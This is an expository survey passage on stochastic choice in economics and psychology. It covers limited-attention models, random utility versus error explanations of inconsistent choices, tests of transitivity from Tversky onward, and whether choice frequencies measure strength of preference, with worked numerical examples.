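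An analyst who took her more frequent choice to be her preference, as the standard error models allow, would get her ranking backwards. He might also find a cycle instead of a ranking. If she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and notices them with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, she chooses X 40% of the time and Y 30% when offered those two. She chooses Y over Z by 50% to 45%, but Z over X by 54% to 40%.

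Adding a third laptop can also reverse which of the two she buys more often. Suppose the shop adds laptop C, which she ranks between A and B and notices with probability 0.8. She still buys A whenever she notices it, which is 30 per cent of the time. But she now buys B only when she notices neither A nor C, so B's share falls from 63 to 12.6 per cent. Luce's axiom rules out this change in the odds between A and B.

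### Finding the ranking by removing options

The analyst can still recover the shopper's ranking by observing how shares change when an option is removed. If the shop stops selling A, B's share rises from 63 to 90 per cent, because she can no longer choose A when she notices both. If the shop stops selling B instead, A's share stays at 30 per cent. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, removing an option raises the shares of the options ranked below it and leaves those ranked above it unchanged, so A must rank above B.

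The noticing probabilities are even easier to find. When A is the only laptop on sale, the shopper buys it exactly as often as she notices it. If the shop always sells at least two laptops, the analyst can work from how often she buys nothing. Let N(A,B) be the probability that she buys nothing when the shop sells A and B. Then

γ(A) = 1 − √(N(A,B) · N(A,C) / N(B,C)).

With γ(C) at 0.8, the three probabilities are 0.07, 0.14 and 0.02. The square root of 0.07 × 0.14 / 0.02 is 0.7, which gives 0.3 for γ(A), as it should. Manzini and Mariotti proved that if their model is true and the analyst knows the choice probabilities on every menu, only one ranking and one set of noticing probabilities fit them.

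That uniqueness depends on accepting the model, because changing taste could produce the same choices. Treat buying nothing as a third option, and suppose the shopper notices everything but her ranking varies:

| Ranking, from best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, nothing | 0.27 |
| A, nothing, B | 0.03 |
| B, nothing, A | 0.63 |
| Nothing above both laptops | 0.07 |

She then buys A 30 per cent of the time and B 63 per cent when both are on sale, and A 30 per cent and B 90 per cent when each is on sale alone, the same figures as before. She now prefers B to A at least 63 per cent of the time, whereas in the attention model she always prefers A. Manzini and Mariotti note that their model is a special case of random utility. To choose between the two accounts, the analyst needs evidence about what she noticed, or a reason to think her taste is stable.

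### When noticing depends on the menu

The assumption that each option attracts attention independently of the others is strong. Manzini and Mariotti point out that withdrawing a blue bus might make people less likely to take the red one, because they would pay less attention to buses. A model with fixed, independent probabilities of noticing each option cannot represent this effect.

Brady and Rehbeck (2016), in *Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility*, allow such connections by giving a weight to each set of options rather than to each option. The formula, which they restate in the supplement to their paper, makes the probability of noticing exactly the set T

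(weight of T) / (sum of the weights of all the sets that the menu contains).

Suppose the menu is A and B, the weight of noticing only A is 1, the weight of noticing only B is 3, and the other weights are negligible. The person chooses A 25 per cent of the time. Now add D, an inferior version of A that draws attention to A, and let the weight of noticing A and D together be 4. She chooses A when she notices both, so A's share rises to 5/8, or 62.5 per cent, which violates regularity.

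This flexibility makes the ranking harder to recover. Removing D lowers A's share even though D is worse, so the analyst cannot use the simple rule about which shares change. He can still compare an option's share with the share of occasions on which the person takes nothing. In the laptop example, the odds of buying B rather than nothing are 9 to 1 whether or not A is on sale (90 to 10 without A, 63 to 7 with A). The odds of buying A rather than nothing are 3 to 7 without B and 30 to 7 with B. Under Brady and Rehbeck's formula, adding a better option leaves these odds unchanged, because the person never chooses the worse option when she considers the better one. Adding a worse option raises them. This again puts A above B, but the method works only if the person is free to take nothing.

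*A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) assumes much less. It requires only that removing an option outside a given consideration set never makes that set less likely. The idea is that sets compete for attention, so eliminating the sets that contain the removed option cannot reduce the attention the others get. The models of Manzini and Mariotti and of Brady and Rehbeck both meet this condition, as do many others.

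Under this condition, if A's share falls when B is removed, the person must prefer A to B. Removing B cannot make her choose A less often when she hasn't noticed B, so she must sometimes have chosen A when she had noticed B. Cattaneo and colleagues show that the choice probabilities reveal no other preferences, except those that follow by transitivity.

The 30–63 record contains no such fall, so it no longer reveals anything about the shopper's preference. She might notice only A 30 per cent of the time and only B 63 per cent of the time, and never compare them. Her choices would then be the same whichever she preferred.

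Assuming a more specific model to get more out of the data can go badly, as in an example from Cattaneo and colleagues. An online shopper prefers x to y and y to z. She makes 85 per cent of her searches on an engine that lists z first, then y, then x. There she sees all three products on her laptop (20 per cent of all her searches), the first two on her tablet (50 per cent) and only the first on her phone (15 per cent). She makes the other 15 per cent of her searches on a second engine, where she sees only y and x. She therefore chooses y 50 per cent of the time, x 35 per cent and z 15 per cent.

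Brady and Rehbeck's model fits her choices from every menu exactly, but the only ranking it permits puts x last. The weaker condition avoids this mistake. If z becomes unavailable, her tablet shows y and x instead of z and y, so she switches to x there and y's share falls from 50 to 15 per cent. The analyst can correctly conclude from this fall that she prefers y to z, but he learns nothing about where x ranks.

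### Evidence from a hard choice and an easy default

In *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2023), Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues tested these models in a large online experiment. They found that random utility could not explain the choices of their subjects as a group, but they could not reject Brady and Rehbeck's model once they let preferences differ between people.

An earlier version of the paper, *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard* (2018), describes 12,297 choices by 2,135 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks. Together, the subjects faced every possible menu of the gambles under study. They had to solve a small puzzle to understand each gamble, and each subject saw the same menu with hard, medium and easy puzzles. They could also choose a default that was worse than the other options but presumably took no effort to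 understand.

Random utility described the choices well when the puzzles were hard and when they were easy, but the two sets of choices required different distributions of preferences. Since the same people faced the same menus for the same money, it is implausible that their tastes changed with the puzzles. With Brady and Rehbeck's model, Aguiar and colleagues could not reject a single distribution of preferences for all three levels of difficulty. Manzini and Mariotti's simpler model was rejected except when the puzzles were hard.

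People might also misjudge options more often when puzzles are harder, so the difference between hard and easy puzzles alone isn't evidence for inattention. The medium puzzles provide stronger evidence, because adding an option sometimes raised the share of people choosing another, which neither changing taste nor independent errors in judging each option's utility can explain. But Aguiar and colleagues found this effect at only one of the three difficulty levels, and failing to reject a model is weaker than confirming it. They estimated that 24 per cent of people may have missed their best option with hard puzzles, 17 per cent with medium ones and 4 per cent with easy ones. These figures assume that Brady and Rehbeck's model is true and that people maximize a particular form of expected utility.

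Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely see people choose from every menu. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose*, use price changes instead. Consider someone whose insurance renews automatically. If she compares all the plans, only price differences matter, so raising the price of her own plan by $100 should make her as likely to switch as lowering the price of every rival by $100. If she looks at the alternatives only when her own plan becomes bad enough, she will respond to the first change and hardly notice the second. The size of this asymmetry indicates how often she pays attention.

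In a laboratory test, participants chose from subsets of ten goods. Without using their knowledge of which goods were in each subset, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl accurately recovered from the choices how often each good had been available and the preferences they would have estimated with that knowledge. This supports the statistical method, but it does not show that shoppers overlook options in the same way, because the experimenters restricted the options themselves.

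Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then studied Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme, in which more than 90 per cent of members stay in the same plan by inertia. Moving members automatically to a cheaper plan could help them if they stay because they never look at other plans. It would achieve little if they stay because getting used to a new plan is hard, since they would opt out. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimated that inattention was common but that members also found it hard to adjust. Moving everyone to a cheaper plan would bring negligible benefits on average, while moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones. A member's decision to stay is therefore poor evidence that she likes her plan better than the cheaper one.

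### What a low share can mean

In Thurstone's model and the logit model, an option chosen less often gets a lower score. In this model, A's 30 per cent share doesn't show how much better A is than B. The shopper would buy A equally often whether she thought it slightly better than B or thought B was junk, as long as she still preferred B to nothing and her attention stayed the same.

On the 63 visits out of 100 when she buys B, she never compares the laptops, so her purchases show neither a change of taste nor a mistake in comparing them. They still fit the error reading in a broad sense, since she has a fixed ranking and fails to get the best option on the menu. Manzini and Mariotti speak of "choice errors". But unlike a tremble, which is equally likely to hurt either option, these errors favour whatever is conspicuous, so the laptop she buys most often may not be the one she prefers.

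Even "error" may be too strong. Brady and Rehbeck describe their model in terms of which options are feasible. If A is out of stock on 70 per cent of the shopper's visits and the analyst does not know it, the calculation is the same as for inattention, but buying B on those visits is the right choice. The voter who refuses to consider a party's candidates may be acting on a conviction that belongs among his preferences.

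Different choices within a group also don't necessarily mean that its members have different preferences. Cattaneo and colleagues note that their model can describe a group whose members share one ranking but notice different options. If 70 people choose B and 30 choose A, all 100 may prefer A, and the 70 may not have noticed it.

### Two options and a forced choice

Many experiments show a subject two options and require her to pick one, so Manzini and Mariotti's model needs a rule for the times when she notices neither. Cattaneo and colleagues present a version that divides each option's choice probability by the total for all the options, as if she looked again until she noticed something. The laptop shares of 30 per cent for A and 63 per cent for B become 30/93 and 63/93, or about 32 and 68 per cent. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would give B a lead of 0.74, although she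 prefers A.

The removal test can't identify her ranking here. If we remove either option, she must pick the other, and its share rises to 100 per cent whichever she prefers. The 70–30 split in favour of A fits both rankings. She may prefer A but notice it only 70 per cent of the time, while always noticing B, or she may prefer B but notice it only 30 per cent of the time, while always noticing A.

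To rule out the second possibility, the analyst needs to know how often she notices both options. If she preferred B, she would choose it every time she noticed both, so she could notice both at most 30 per cent of the time. An experimenter who can show that she seriously considered both options in more than 30 per cent of the trials can conclude that she prefers A. Tracking her eyes may not be enough, because such measures are only correlates of consideration, as Abaluck and Adams-Prassl observe.

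A person who is shown two options side by side and told to examine both may well notice both every time. The model then predicts that she always makes the same choice, so any variation in her choices must have another cause. She could still be failing to pay attention, but to a feature of an option rather than to the option itself. For example, someone choosing between two flats may visit both but overlook the busy road outside one. She has considered both flats but compared them wrongly, which is the kind of mistake a Fechner error was meant to describe.

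## Experiments that separate changing taste from error

When a person has examined two options and chooses differently between them on different days, either her ranking has changed or she has failed to choose by it. Her choice probability could be the same in both cases, so experimenters also check whether she ever picks a plainly worse option, whether answers given close together in time are more alike, and whether her choices form a cycle.

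### Where the two readings disagree

Suppose gamble A pays $95 or $12 with equal chances, and gamble B pays $84 or $10 with equal chances. Anyone who wants more money prefers A whatever their mood. If choices vary only because tastes change, nobody will choose B, but a person who makes mistakes sometimes will. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, gives this example and notes that some people do choose plainly worse gambles, although no theorist believes they prefer them. Models whose only randomness is Fechner error predict too many such choices.

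The timing of answers can also help separate changing taste from error. A mood or an attitude to risk usually lasts for a while, so if taste is changing, answers given close together should be more alike than answers given far apart. Slips should not produce this pattern, because a slip on one occasion should not make a slip on the next more likely. The absence of the pattern would not count against changing taste, though, because a person might draw a new ranking for each choice.

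Cycles can count against either reading, changing taste or error. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example in which a student repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She chooses whichever place is nearer to the building where she has just taught, so the cycle comes from three transitive rankings, one for each building. A fixed ranking could produce the cycle only if she got one of the comparisons wrong more often than right.

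Bob's advisor looks more sensible. He picks the alumni center over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. But no mixture of rankings can produce these figures. Each of the first two preferences would be absent only 10 per cent of the time, so he would hold both at least 80 per cent of the time, and whenever he held both he would pick the alumni center over the coffee shop. A fixed ranking can explain his choices if he errs on 10 per cent of the two easier comparisons and 30 per cent of the harder one.

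### Tversky's cycles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles. In his main experiment, eight students chose between five gambles, two at a time. They faced each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between so that they would not remember earlier answers. *Intransitive and Transitive Preferences*, a later study of the same task, explains that Tversky kept the time frame short and controlled the context to limit changes in preference.

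The gambles that Regenwetter and colleagues used when they repeated the experiment show the idea:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 46% | $22.40 |
| B | 42% | $23.80 |
| C | 38% | $25.20 |
| D | 33% | $26.60 |
| E | 29% | $28.00 |

Neighbouring gambles have almost the same chance of winning, so a person might ignore the small difference and take the larger prize. She would then choose B over A, C over B, D over C and E over D. The difference in chances between A and E is too large to ignore, so she might choose A over E. Her preferences would form a cycle even though her taste never changed and she never made a mistake.

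Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time, and he concluded that some students had cyclical preferences. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his data with the correct statistical distribution and found that only one of the violations of transitivity was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

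They also objected to the majority rule, because a person like Jim's advisor has transitive preferences whenever she chooses and still violates the rule. They tested the triangle inequality instead, which is a complete test of changing rankings when there are only five gambles. Tversky's students did not violate it significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets from other studies, each of which pooled the choices of many people. Twelve violated the inequality, four of them significantly. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in 107 tests at the 5 per cent level.

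Regenwetter and colleagues ran their own version of Tversky's experiment, in which 18 people answered each question 20 times. They concluded that changing but transitive rankings could account for the choices. Birnbaum examined the same data and agreed that it contained little evidence for the cycles Tversky had claimed. None of the 18 showed Tversky's complete pattern. But Birnbaum thought the most common pattern was a single ranking with errors. Most participants satisfied both the triangle inequality and the majority rule, so the test of transitivity gave no reason to attribute the variation in their choices to changing taste.

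One participant may have been an exception. He chose C over B 80 per cent of the time, D over C 85 per cent, E over D 90 per cent, and B over E 80 per cent. He gave all four answers together in 12 of the 20 repetitions. A transitive ranking can contain at most three of these four preferences, so if he drew a new ranking for each answer, he would give all four together at most 0.75⁴, or 31.6 per cent, of the time. Even at that rate, the chance of seeing them together 12 or more times would be 0.8 per cent. Birnbaum was still cautious, because five gambles give five sets of four in which to find a cycle.

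Other evidence is mixed but leans the same way. Ranyard and Taylor note in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky, while more recent work cast doubt on his evidence. Different gambles may still produce real cycles. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna that used gambles in which each beats the next more than half the time, as with certain sets of dice. Butler and Pogrebna concluded that the cycles in their subjects' choices came from intransitive preferences, not noise.

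### Same shares, different answers

Birnbaum's main objection was that the triangle inequality depends only on the overall share for each pair, not on which answers a person gave together. Suppose someone compares A with B, B with C, and A with C once in each of 100 blocks of questions. In 66 blocks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34 she reverses all three answers. Every block contains a cycle, but her answers satisfy the inequality, because the three shares of 66 per cent add up to 1.98 and the limit is 2. Someone with three equally likely transitive rankings could have almost the same shares.

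Regenwetter and colleagues did without this information by assuming that every answer was an independent draw from the person's distribution over rankings. They put filler questions between the comparisons to make this assumption more plausible, but they did not test whether the fillers worked.

Birnbaum reanalyzed data from 18 participants who had answered the same questions 20 times, to test whether their answers were independent and their choice probabilities constant. For each participant, he calculated how often the answers in each pair of repetitions agreed, then correlated that agreement with how far apart the repetitions were. Agreement fell with distance for 15 of the 18, and the median correlation was −0.58. If the answers were independent and the probabilities constant, agreement would fall with distance for 15 or more participants only about 4 times in 1,000.

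This looks like evidence for slowly changing taste, and Birnbaum shows that such a change could easily occur with these gambles. In a standard model of how people weigh probabilities, gradually changing one number completely reverses the ranking A, B, C, D, E. However, a fixed ranking with fewer and fewer errors can produce the same correlation. Suppose a person errs 40 per cent of the time in the early blocks and 10 per cent of the time in the late ones. Two early blocks will agree on 52 per cent of the questions and two late ones on 82 per cent, an average of 67 per cent. An early block and a late one will agree on only 58 per cent, although her ranking never changed.

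Another experiment by Birnbaum and Jeffrey Bahra is harder to explain by errors. They separated blocks of 20 choices by at least 75 other questions. A few participants followed one ranking perfectly for two or more blocks, and later followed the opposite ranking perfectly for two or more. To produce this pattern, someone with a fixed ranking would have to make no errors in one set of blocks and get every choice wrong in the other. Someone who drew a new ranking for every choice would hardly ever produce such long runs. These participants had evidently changed what they wanted, or at least the rule by which they chose, and stuck with the change for a while.

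### Estimating errors from repeated questions

Birnbaum and his collaborators developed what they call the true-and-error model to use this kind of information. They assume that a person's preferences stay the same within a block but may change between blocks, and that each answer within a block has an independent chance of being wrong. The experimenter asks each question twice in a block, separated by other questions. If the person gives different answers, exactly one of them must be an error. With an error rate of e, this happens with probability

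2e(1 − e).

If people change their answer to the choice between the $95 and $84 gambles 18 per cent of the time, for example, the error rate is 10 per cent. An experimenter should then expect people to pick the worse gamble 10 per cent of the time even if they all prefer the better one. Under a model of changing taste without errors, those choices would refute the theory that people prefer more money.

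The method also estimates how many people prefer each option. Let p be the share who truly prefer a safer gamble S to a riskier one R. A person chooses S both times if she prefers it and makes no errors, or if she prefers R and errs twice, so

P(S both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

Birnbaum applied this to 327 people who had answered ten such questions twice. For the comparison of A with B, 181 people chose the safer gamble both times, 75 chose the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. By the best estimates, 72 per cent preferred the safer gamble and the error rate was 12 per cent. These figures predict about 184, 74 and 69 people, close to the actual numbers. If the two answers had been independent, only about 55 per cent of people would have repeated their answer, but 78 per cent did. For all ten questions, the data contradicted independence and were compatible with the true-and-error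 model.

That comparison is weaker evidence against changing taste than it appears. Each person answered each question only twice, so stable differences between people are enough to explain why answers were repeated so often. The test shows that an analyst must not treat 327 people as one person answering 327 times, but it does not show that the 71 who switched had made mistakes.

The method assumes that a person's taste stays fixed between two presentations of a question, so it cannot show this. If taste changes in those few minutes, the model counts the change as an error. The method also assumes that people who prefer S err as often as people who prefer R, which would be false if one of the gambles were more conspicuous. Birnbaum points out that when one person's answers are independent, a fixed set of preferences with a suitable error rate for each question predicts exactly the same combinations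 of answers as a new draw of preferences for every choice. Only the limits on cycles could then separate the two approaches.

### When taste varies and people also err

If people choose plainly worse gambles, but only rarely, a natural step is to include both changing tastes and error in one model. In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (2002), Graham Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Robert Sugden compared random preferences, Fechner errors and trembles as explanations of repeated choices between gambles. Random preferences combined with a tremble fit the choices best. In that model, a person's attitude to risk varies from one choice to the next, and she occasionally chooses at random. The trembles became rarer with experience, as one would expect if they came from lapses or unfamiliarity with the task.

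The fit is evidence that one source is not enough, but a good fit cannot identify the sources by itself. Competing models can fit almost equally well. Apesteguia and Ballester analysed 87 people's pooled choices and found that the logit model could account for at most 74 per cent of the data and a model with varying risk aversion for at most 78 per cent. Because the choices were pooled, differences between people could also explain the second model's better fit.

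Combining the sources has an awkward consequence, as Bhatia and Loomes's example of the sure five dollars showed. Their chooser's exponent α averages 0.9, so her central taste is slightly averse to risk. The gamble, an even chance of $10 or nothing, has an advantage in utility of

0.5 · 10^α − 5^α,

and a logit error with λ set to 1 turns this into a choice probability. If α stayed at 0.9, the advantage would be −0.29 and she would choose the gamble 43 per cent of the time. Her most frequent choice would correctly show that she prefers the sure money.

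Now let α vary evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. The utility difference changes very unevenly:

| α | Gamble's advantage | Probability of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.65 | 34% |
| 0.9 | −0.29 | 43% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.3 | 1.87 | 87% |

On the 60 per cent of occasions when she prefers the sure money, she still takes the gamble about 38 per cent of the time. On the other 40 per cent, she takes it about 73 per cent of the time. Bhatia and Loomes give the overall probability as 53 per cent, though these figures work out to nearer 52.

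Her most frequent choice is therefore misleading, even though both the variation in her taste and her errors are symmetrical. An analyst who knew that only one of the two was present could have safely relied on the majority choice. Comparisons between people can mislead too. Bhatia and Loomes imagine a man who takes this gamble 53 per cent of the time and a woman who takes it 47 per cent of the time. He looks less risk-averse, but if his taste varies and hers does not, he is the more risk-averse of the two, with an average α of about 0.9 compared with about 0.95 for her.

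Varying preferences and errors can together produce what looks like a well-known violation of expected utility theory. People often choose $8 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $10, but choose a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 25 per cent chance of $8. Expected utility theory forbids this reversal, because the second pair of gambles is the first with the chances divided by four. In Bhatia and Loomes's model, a person who on average weighs probabilities correctly and values each dollar equally will show the same reversal in her most frequent choices if her weighting of probabilities varies and she also makes errors. The reversal is therefore not enough to show that someone has a stable bias.

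### Varying one's answers on purpose

Both readings assume that a person tries to pick the better option each time. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva questioned this assumption in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017). They told subjects that the same question would be repeated, and the subjects still varied their answers. Dong and Liu (2019), in *Stochastic Choice: Rational or Erroneous?*, report that some of these subjects paid for a physical device to randomize their choice.

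Someone whose taste changes from moment to moment would have no reason to pay for a coin flip to decide between two options, because she could simply take the one she preferred at that moment, and the coin might give her the other. Someone who has a fixed ranking but sometimes makes mistakes would not pay either, because she is trying to avoid the worse option. Paying also rules out simple indifference, since an indifferent person could pick either option for free.

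Deliberate randomization makes sense if a person prefers a chance of each option to either one for certain. The economist Mark Machina gave the example of a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, because she wants both to have a chance. Her preference is stable and she carries it out without error. But an observer who recorded only which child got the treat would see a 50–50 split and might think she kept changing her favourite.

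Her preference violates expected utility theory, in which a coin toss between two options is worth the average of the two and so can't be better than both. When the options are gambles, people might randomize to hedge. Suppose A pays $20 if a card is red and B pays $20 if it is black. In Dong and Liu's model, a person who tosses a coin between A and B sees herself as getting an expected $10 whichever colour comes up, and she may prefer that to depending on one colour. Others have suggested that people randomize to limit their regret about a bad decision.

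Dong and Liu compared this model with several random utility models on people's choices between gambles. It did better for 30 to 89 per cent of subjects, depending on the rival, and worse for at most 2 per cent. But when Enrica Carbone and John Hey earlier tried to fit a different model of deliberate randomization, they succeeded for only one of 44 subjects, so the fit depends heavily on the formula. The willingness to pay is better evidence than either fit, because it is a separate choice that the other explanations do not predict. It does not show how often people randomize when a question comes up only once, and announcing the repetitions may have encouraged subjects to spread their answers.

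The true-and-error method also fails when people randomize on purpose. If a woman wants a 70–30 mixture of A and B and randomizes independently each time she is asked, her answers to two presentations of the choice will differ 42 per cent of the time, and the method will yield a preference for A with an error rate of 30 per cent.

### How much variation is left to explain

For choices between gambles, the evidence is strongest against the simplest version of changing taste, in which a person draws a new ranking for each choice and never makes a mistake. People sometimes choose plainly worse gambles, and their choices are not independent over time. A single fixed ranking with errors describes many people better, but it cannot explain people who consistently follow one ranking and later follow its opposite, or people who pay to randomize.

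Much of the variation in pooled data comes from people disagreeing with each other, rather than from changing taste or error. Of Birnbaum's 327 participants, 183 changed their answer on at most one of the ten repeated questions. Among these reliable participants, 141 had the same transitive ranking and 17 had exactly the opposite one, so most of the differences in their answers were disagreements between people. Their estimated error rates were between 0 and 4 per cent, compared with 9 to 32 per cent for the other 144. Analysts have to decide what counts as error mainly for people like those 144.

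More elaborate models will not separate changing taste from error without further evidence. Dong and Liu note that any utility function can be rewritten as any other if the distribution of errors is changed to match, so the same choices could come from a person with a risk aversion of 0.1 or of 100. Bhatia and Loomes, who want analysts to model both changing taste and error, acknowledge that nobody can yet diagnose the right form of the noise from choice data alone. Collecting single answers from more people would narrow the possibilities much less than asking the same person the same questions at several intervals, including some with a plainly worse option, and offering her a coin to toss.

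## Whether choice probabilities measure strength of preference

Davidson and Marschak define utility differences so that someone who picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, but C over D only 60 per cent, has a stronger preference between A and B than between C and D. The Fechner model gives a reason to accept this. If people make fewer mistakes when the utility difference is larger, then rarer mistakes indicate a larger difference.

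### A scale built from frequencies

The Bradley–Terry model converts 90 and 60 per cent into score differences of 2.197 and 0.405, which makes the first preference 5.4 times as strong as the second. Thurstone's Case V makes it 5.1 times as strong. These ratios depend on the curve the analyst assumes, but the economist Gérard Debreu proved in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that he need not assume one. The main requirement is a condition on four options, which Davidson and Marschak call the quadruple condition. For any a, b, c and d,

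if P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).

Suppose that higher choice frequencies mean larger differences on a utility scale u. If a is chosen over b at least as often as c is chosen over d, then u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d). Adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides shows that u(a) − u(c) is at least u(b) − u(d), so a must be chosen over c at least as often as b is chosen over d. Debreu proved the converse for options that vary finely enough. If choice frequencies always meet this condition, such a scale exists, and its utilities are cardinal. As Davidson and Marschak state his theorem, if b beats a more than 70 per cent of the time and c beats a less than 70 per cent of the time, some other option must beat a exactly 70 per cent of the time, and the same holds for other percentages. The probability of choosing x over z must also depend continuously on the probabilities of choosing x over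 y and y over z.

The analyst builds the scale by looking for midpoints. If a person picks A over M exactly as often as she picks M over B, M lies halfway between A and B. Suppose both frequencies are 60 per cent and she picks A over B 70 per cent of the time. For her, a 70 per cent choice reflects twice the utility difference of a 60 per cent choice. The analyst learns this from her choices, without assuming a normal or logistic curve.

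Davidson and Marschak also derived a way to check choice frequencies against choices between gambles. If P(a,b) is at least P(c,d), then u(a) + u(d) should be at least u(b) + u(c). The person should therefore choose an even chance of a or d over an even chance of b or c at least half the time. If she doesn't, the two methods rank the utility differences differently, so they cannot both be measuring the same thing.

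Their experiment tested weaker consequences of the theory. Seventeen Stanford students bet small sums on dice marked with nonsense syllables. In a pilot study, students had almost always repeated their earlier answers, apparently because they remembered them, so nobody in the main experiment saw the same pair of bets twice. With only one answer per pair, Davidson and Marschak could not estimate any choice probability, so they grouped the answers in threes and counted cycles.

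Random answers would form a cycle in 25 per cent of the triples. Strong stochastic transitivity, which the quadruple condition implies, would reduce that share to 13.75 per cent if all the probabilities it allows were equally likely. Each student answered 76 triples that compared bets and 76 that compared utility differences. On average, 10.4 per cent of the first kind and 10.7 per cent of the second formed cycles. By Davidson and Marschak's decision rule, 15 of the 17 students passed each test of strong transitivity.

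These results are better evidence that the students had rankings than that their choice probabilities measured strength of preference. A student who followed a fixed ranking without error would produce no cycles, but her choice probabilities would all be 0 or 1, however strong her preferences were. A student who drew a new ranking for each triple, and kept to it for all three answers, would also produce no cycles, even if her choice probabilities violated the quadruple condition.

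### A trip to Paris and one dollar

An analyst who treats choice frequency as a measure of strength of preference has to assume that the chance of an error depends only on the utility difference. There is good evidence that it depends at least partly on this difference. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) write that people judge two stimuli more accurately when the stimuli differ more, and call this perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. They add that the pattern extends to matters of taste, such as favorite colors, where researchers measure the difference using people's own ratings.

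Researchers have also looked for the pattern using brain activity as a measure of value. In *Neural Random Utility*, Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed an experiment in which subjects in a brain scanner viewed 20 consumer goods and later, outside the scanner, chose between every pair of goods twice. The subjects reversed 9.3 per cent of their choices. The original researchers predicted that subjects would choose whichever good had produced more activity in certain brain regions. They were right 56 per cent of the time overall and 83 per cent of the time for the goods furthest apart in the ranking by activity.

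The higher figure could partly reflect errors in measuring brain activity, which Webb and colleagues found to be very large. When two goods are far apart in measured activity, the measurements are more likely to rank them correctly, so predictions would be better for those goods even if the subjects never made a mistake. Webb and colleagues found that the size of the difference in activity helped predict choices. But they also note a contrary result from Agranov and Ortoleva, who found no significant relationship between the difference in two lotteries' estimated expected utility and how often subjects changed their answers.

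Even if larger differences make errors rarer, other things may affect errors too. Imagine a woman who is torn between free trips to Paris and Rome and picks each half the time. If she can have Paris plus one dollar or Paris alone, she always takes the dollar. If she can have Paris plus one dollar or Rome, she is still torn, and her choice probability stays near 50 per cent.

If utility is measured by choice frequencies, Paris and Rome have the same utility for someone who picks them equally often. Paris plus a dollar should therefore have the same lead over Rome as over Paris alone. But she chooses it over Paris alone 100 per cent of the time and over Rome about 50 per cent of the time.

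The problem also arises when no choice is certain, so Davidson and Marschak could not avoid it by replying that their theory excludes choices made with certainty. If the dollar is replaced with a slightly better hotel breakfast, which she occasionally overlooks, she may pick the improved trip over the plain one 95 per cent of the time but still pick the improved trip over Rome only 51 per cent of the time.

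The check against gambles shows how badly choice frequencies can mismeasure strength of preference. Suppose she also picks Paris over a week in a dull seaside town 90 per cent of the time. By the frequencies, the better breakfast matters more to her than going to Paris instead of the seaside. If that were right, she should choose an even chance of Paris with the better breakfast or the week at the seaside over a certain trip to Paris at least half the time, but hardly anyone would take that gamble.

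This happens because similar options are easier to compare. The two trips to Paris include the same museums and the same weather, so she can ignore them and consider only the dollar. To choose between Paris and Rome, she has to weigh many differences, and her judgment of them varies by much more than the value of a dollar. McCausland's shopper likewise always notices the sliver missing from an apple but wavers between apples and pears.

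Thurstone's general law allows for this through r, the correlation between two impressions. If each trip has a dispersion of 1, the dollar adds 0.01 to the scale value, and her impressions of Paris and Rome are uncorrelated, she picks Paris plus a dollar over Rome 50.3 per cent of the time. Her impressions of Paris with and without the dollar rise and fall together, so r is 1, the difference between them never varies, and she always takes the dollar. Case V, which sets r to zero, would give 50.3 per cent for both choices.

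Tversky's 1972 model of elimination by aspects explains the same pattern without giving whole options a utility. A person picks a feature at random, with probability proportional to its weight, or importance, and eliminates any option that lacks it. Features that both options share don't affect the choice between them. Suppose the features found only in Paris have a total weight of 100, those found only in Rome also have 100, and the dollar has 1. She picks Paris plus a dollar over Rome with probability 101/201, or 50.2 per cent. She always picks Paris plus a dollar over plain Paris, because the dollar is the only difference.

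A Fechner model in which the scale parameter λ is smaller for similar options also fits the pattern, but choice frequency no longer measures the utility difference. If someone chooses one option over another 90 per cent of the time, the utility difference could be large and the options hard to compare, or it could be small and the options easy to compare. The analyst needs separate evidence about similarity, or has to compare choice frequencies only across pairs that are equally easy to compare.

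### Often preferred, but only slightly

On the fluctuating-taste reading, a choice probability measures how often a ranking holds, so it can be high even when little is at stake. Suppose a man chooses a blue pen over a black one on 98 days out of 100, but hardly minds if someone else has taken it. On 55 days out of 100 he badly wants to keep his job, and on the other 45 he is desperate to resign. The logit formula gives a score difference of 3.89 for the pens and 0.20 for the job. The difference is larger for the pens because his preference between them is steadier, even though he cares far more about the job every day.

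Steadiness is useful to know about if someone is ordering his pens for the next year, but it is only one thing "strength" could mean. It could also mean how much he cares at the moment he chooses, or the average utility difference over many occasions. That average can favor the option he chooses less often, as when A is better by 1 on 70 occasions and B is better by 10 on the other 30.

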